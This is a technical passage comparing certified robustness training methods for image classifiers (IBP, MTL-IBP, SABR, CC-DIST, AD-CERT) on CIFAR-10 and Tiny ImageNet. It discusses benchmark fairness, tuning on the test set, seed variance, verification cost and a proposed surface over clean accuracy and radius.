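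Differences in code probably explain little. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in their own library and got broadly similar results. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, for example, clean accuracy was 80.04% and certified accuracy with CROWN was 50.09%, compared with the published 80.11% and 51.35%.

### What CTBENCH shows

Mao and colleagues wanted to know how much of the reported progress in certified training would remain if every method had the same code, network, verifier and careful tuning. Their stated goal was to maximize certified accuracy, and they treated any gain in clean accuracy as a bonus. The benchmark therefore gives one main operating point per method, near the end of its clean-certified trade-off curve where certified accuracy is highest.

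Their results show that much of the newer methods' advantage at large radii came from weak baselines. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's published verified error was 8.2% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best newer methods. Under common conditions, the difference shrank to 2.5%. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy was still more than eight points higher than IBP's.

The benchmark can't be used to compare two methods at equal clean accuracy, which can make an older method look worse than it is. At 8/255, MTL-IBP has 5.8 points more clean accuracy than IBP in the benchmark, at almost the same certified accuracy. On the retuned fronts, the difference is only 1.6 points. An IBP network with 35.09% certified accuracy has 52.59% clean accuracy, and an MTL-IBP network with 35.27% certified accuracy has 54.18%.

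The benchmark also includes per-image results, which a front leaves out. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks could certify each test image. At 8/255, none of the networks could certify 5,206 of the 10,000 images, and all six could certify 2,268. If the networks had failed independently, those numbers would have been 766 and 18. The methods that tie at 8/255 therefore succeed and fail largely on the same images, which suggests that some images are hard for this whole family of methods.

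### AD-CERT and CC-DIST

Two methods from 2026 show how much a comparison can depend on the operating point. Both train a certified student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, which has high clean accuracy but almost no certificates.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-DIST, which adds a penalty to the loss of CC-IBP, a method closely related to MTL-IBP but that mixes logit differences. The penalty is the squared distance between the student's and the teacher's features, which are the values that enter the last layer. The teacher's features come from the clean image. The student's are a mixture of its features on an attacked image and their IBP bounds, with the same α as in CC-IBP.

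AD-CERT compares class probabilities instead of features. It trains the student to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and adds the ordinary IBP loss. The teacher therefore does not directly affect the part of the loss that tightens the bounds.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, the June 2026 paper that introduced AD-CERT, compares it with CC-DIST using the same teacher, code, verifier and settings. Averaged over three benchmarks, CC-DIST's clean accuracy is 1.69 points higher and AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 3.52 points higher. Neither method dominates the other on average or on any single benchmark.

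That experiment used the settings chosen for AD-CERT. The next table adds De Palma's results for CC-DIST, averaged over six training runs. Each pair again gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent.

| Test radius | AD-CERT | CC-DIST with AD-CERT's settings | CC-DIST, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21, 65.20 | 81.04, 59.80 | 81.59, 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49, 35.60 | 54.32, 34.55 | 55.18, 35.05 |
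| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38, 27.68 | 43.79, 23.57 | 43.86, 27.61 |

On every benchmark, De Palma's version of CC-DIST dominates the version in the controlled experiment. With De Palma's figures, AD-CERT's average lead in certified accuracy shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.5, and CC-DIST's lead in clean accuracy grows from 1.7 to 2.2.

This changes which method a user should prefer. If a share p of inputs carries the worst possible perturbation and the rest carry none, AD-CERT is the better choice under the controlled averages when p exceeds about 32%. With De Palma's results for CC-DIST, it is the better choice only when p exceeds about 83%.

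The AD-CERT paper acknowledges that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could reduce the gap. It also notes that the weight on the IBP bounds and the ℓ1 penalty already match De Palma's, which leaves the teacher as the main difference, and reports a similar pattern with other teachers. The cause of the weaker results is therefore uncertain, but De Palma's results show that matching features does not by itself prevent high certified accuracy. Different verifiers are unlikely to explain a gap of four or five points, since Mao and colleagues found that two branch-and-bound verifiers disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255.

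Both methods also need comparison with well-tuned older ones. The AD-CERT paper takes most of its baselines from *CTBENCH* and claims the highest certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where its main result is 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy. The retuned SABR network is better on both measures, at 40.61% and 28.86%. At 2/255, AD-CERT's main result (79.21% clean, 65.08% certified) exceeds both accuracies of the retuned MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy, but by only 0.1 and 0.5 points.

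De Palma's comparison of CC-DIST with plain CC-IBP is more convincing, because it repeats both methods six times. At 2/255, imitating the teacher adds 1.8 points of clean accuracy and 0.9 points of certified accuracy, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Moving along an existing front can't improve both accuracies at once. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is clear.

### Tuning on the test set

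Most of these numbers are probably too high, because researchers tuned the settings on the test images. De Palma and colleagues say they tuned on the evaluation sets to follow what seemed to be standard practice. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main fronts, but called the practice clearly problematic and measured its effect.

In their second CIFAR-10 search, they chose the settings on held-out training images. The fronts were worse for every method at 2/255 and nearly always worse at 8/255, and they conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. The smaller training set may account for part of the difference. Retraining on all the images with the validation-tuned settings would separate this effect from that of choosing the settings on held-out images.

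Tuning on the test set exaggerates accuracy because the search keeps the configurations that happen to do well on those images. This need not change the ranking of methods if all benefit equally, but a method with more settings or a larger search budget has more chances to benefit. The 2026 search gave each method the same budget of 300 networks, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

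### Lucky training runs

The search trains each configuration only once, so chance can put a mediocre configuration on the front or keep a good one off it. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the configurations on their 2/255 fronts with three seeds, the average results no longer formed a front because some configurations dominated others.

*CTBENCH* reports 64.41% certified accuracy as its main MTL-IBP result at 2/255, but the average over three seeds is 64.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. For IBP, the main result is 55.99% and the average is 55.32%, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points. Mao and colleagues add that earlier papers ran three seeds and reported only the best result.

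If ten equally good configurations vary in certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, the best of them will look about 0.57 points better than the average. That exceeds AD-CERT's average lead of 0.37 points over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Training every configuration several times during the search would reduce this bias, but Kaulen and colleagues consider it computationally infeasible.

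### The cost of a front

The next table adds up the hours that Kaulen and colleagues list for all four methods, on machines with Nvidia H100 graphics cards.

| Test radius | Search | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 hours | 3,883 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 hours | 1,605 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 hours | 1,714 hours |

Verification takes most of the time at 2/255, where branch and bound adds the most certificates. Verifying an MTL-IBP network there takes an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 131 hours for the whole test set, and the front has ten such networks. On Tiny ImageNet, training takes longer than verification. Limiting verification to 250 seconds per image instead of 1,000 would cut the verification time for SABR on that dataset from 888 to 445 hours without changing the front.

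Shortening the search is riskier. Good approximations of the front often appeared after 50 of the 100 trials per seed, but the dominated area for SABR on Tiny ImageNet grew by another 7% between trials 50 and 75. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, it still grew by 2.9% in the last 25 trials, so a longer search might have improved that front.

### What the search may have missed

To save time, the search applied its 40% certified accuracy floor to estimates from fast verifiers rather than to the results of complete verification, so it may have excluded some good networks. Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network at 2/255 has 64.41% certified accuracy under complete verification but only 23.31% under IBP and CROWN-IBP. The search also used full CROWN, which gives tighter bounds, but a network like this could still have fallen below the floor.

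Kaulen and colleagues checked how well the fast estimates ranked networks only for those that reached the final fronts, so they did not test the ranking of discarded networks. They also argue that the field should aim for networks that take little compute to verify. If so, a preference for such networks is partly an advantage.

Because of the floors, the fronts also stop short of the methods' limits. With very little weight on the IBP bounds, SABR and MTL-IBP turn into adversarial training, which reaches almost 89% clean accuracy at 2/255 but hardly any certified accuracy. The fronts don't show whether a network with 85% clean accuracy and 30% certified accuracy exists.

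### A surface over clean accuracy and radius

Each front covers a single test radius, and Kaulen and colleagues trained separate networks for 2/255 and 8/255. A fuller description would be a surface,

S(a, r) = the highest certified accuracy at radius r among networks with clean accuracy of at least a.

S is the highest certified accuracy at test radius r among networks with clean accuracy of at least a. Fixing r and varying a gives the trade-off front between clean and certified accuracy. Setting a to zero and varying r gives the accuracy-radius frontier. S never rises as a or r grows, because a stricter clean-accuracy requirement excludes networks and a larger ball is harder to certify.

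The existing fronts constrain the surface only loosely between their radii. For example, at a clean accuracy of at least 60% and a radius of 4/255, S(60%, 4/255) is between 28.33% and 64.61% among the networks on these fronts. The lower bound comes from the IBP network with 62.20% clean accuracy, which has certificates for 28.33% of images at 8/255 that also hold at 4/255. The upper bound holds because no network on the 2/255 fronts has certificates for more than 64.61% of images at 2/255, and no network on the 8/255 fronts has a clean accuracy above 62.20%.

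Measuring the surface would narrow that range and show where the ranking of methods changes. SABR's best certified accuracy is 8.5 points above IBP's at 2/255, but the two are almost equal at 8/255. These fronts don't show whether most of the advantage disappears by 3/255 or lasts until 7/255, or whether it disappears sooner at high clean accuracy than at low. The surface would also show whether one network can stay close to the best at several radii or whether each radius needs its own network.

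No published study appears to have measured such a surface for interval-trained networks. The MNIST sweep by Gowal and colleagues comes close. It follows twelve networks over many radii, but varies only the training radius and the network size. The measurement is much easier for smoothed classifiers because one certification run gives the whole curve. The four noise levels that Cohen and colleagues tested already give a coarse version of the surface.

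Certifying the ten MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front at five radii would take about 1,040 hours with a 100-second limit, if every radius took as long as 2/255. Those ten would not be enough, because a network that is not on the front at 2/255 may be on it at 4/255. A faster approach would be to keep all 300 networks from a search, run CROWN on them at every radius, and use a complete verifier only on the most promising ones. The search would also need to include networks trained for larger radii, since few of those trained for 2/255 are likely to be among the best at 8/255.
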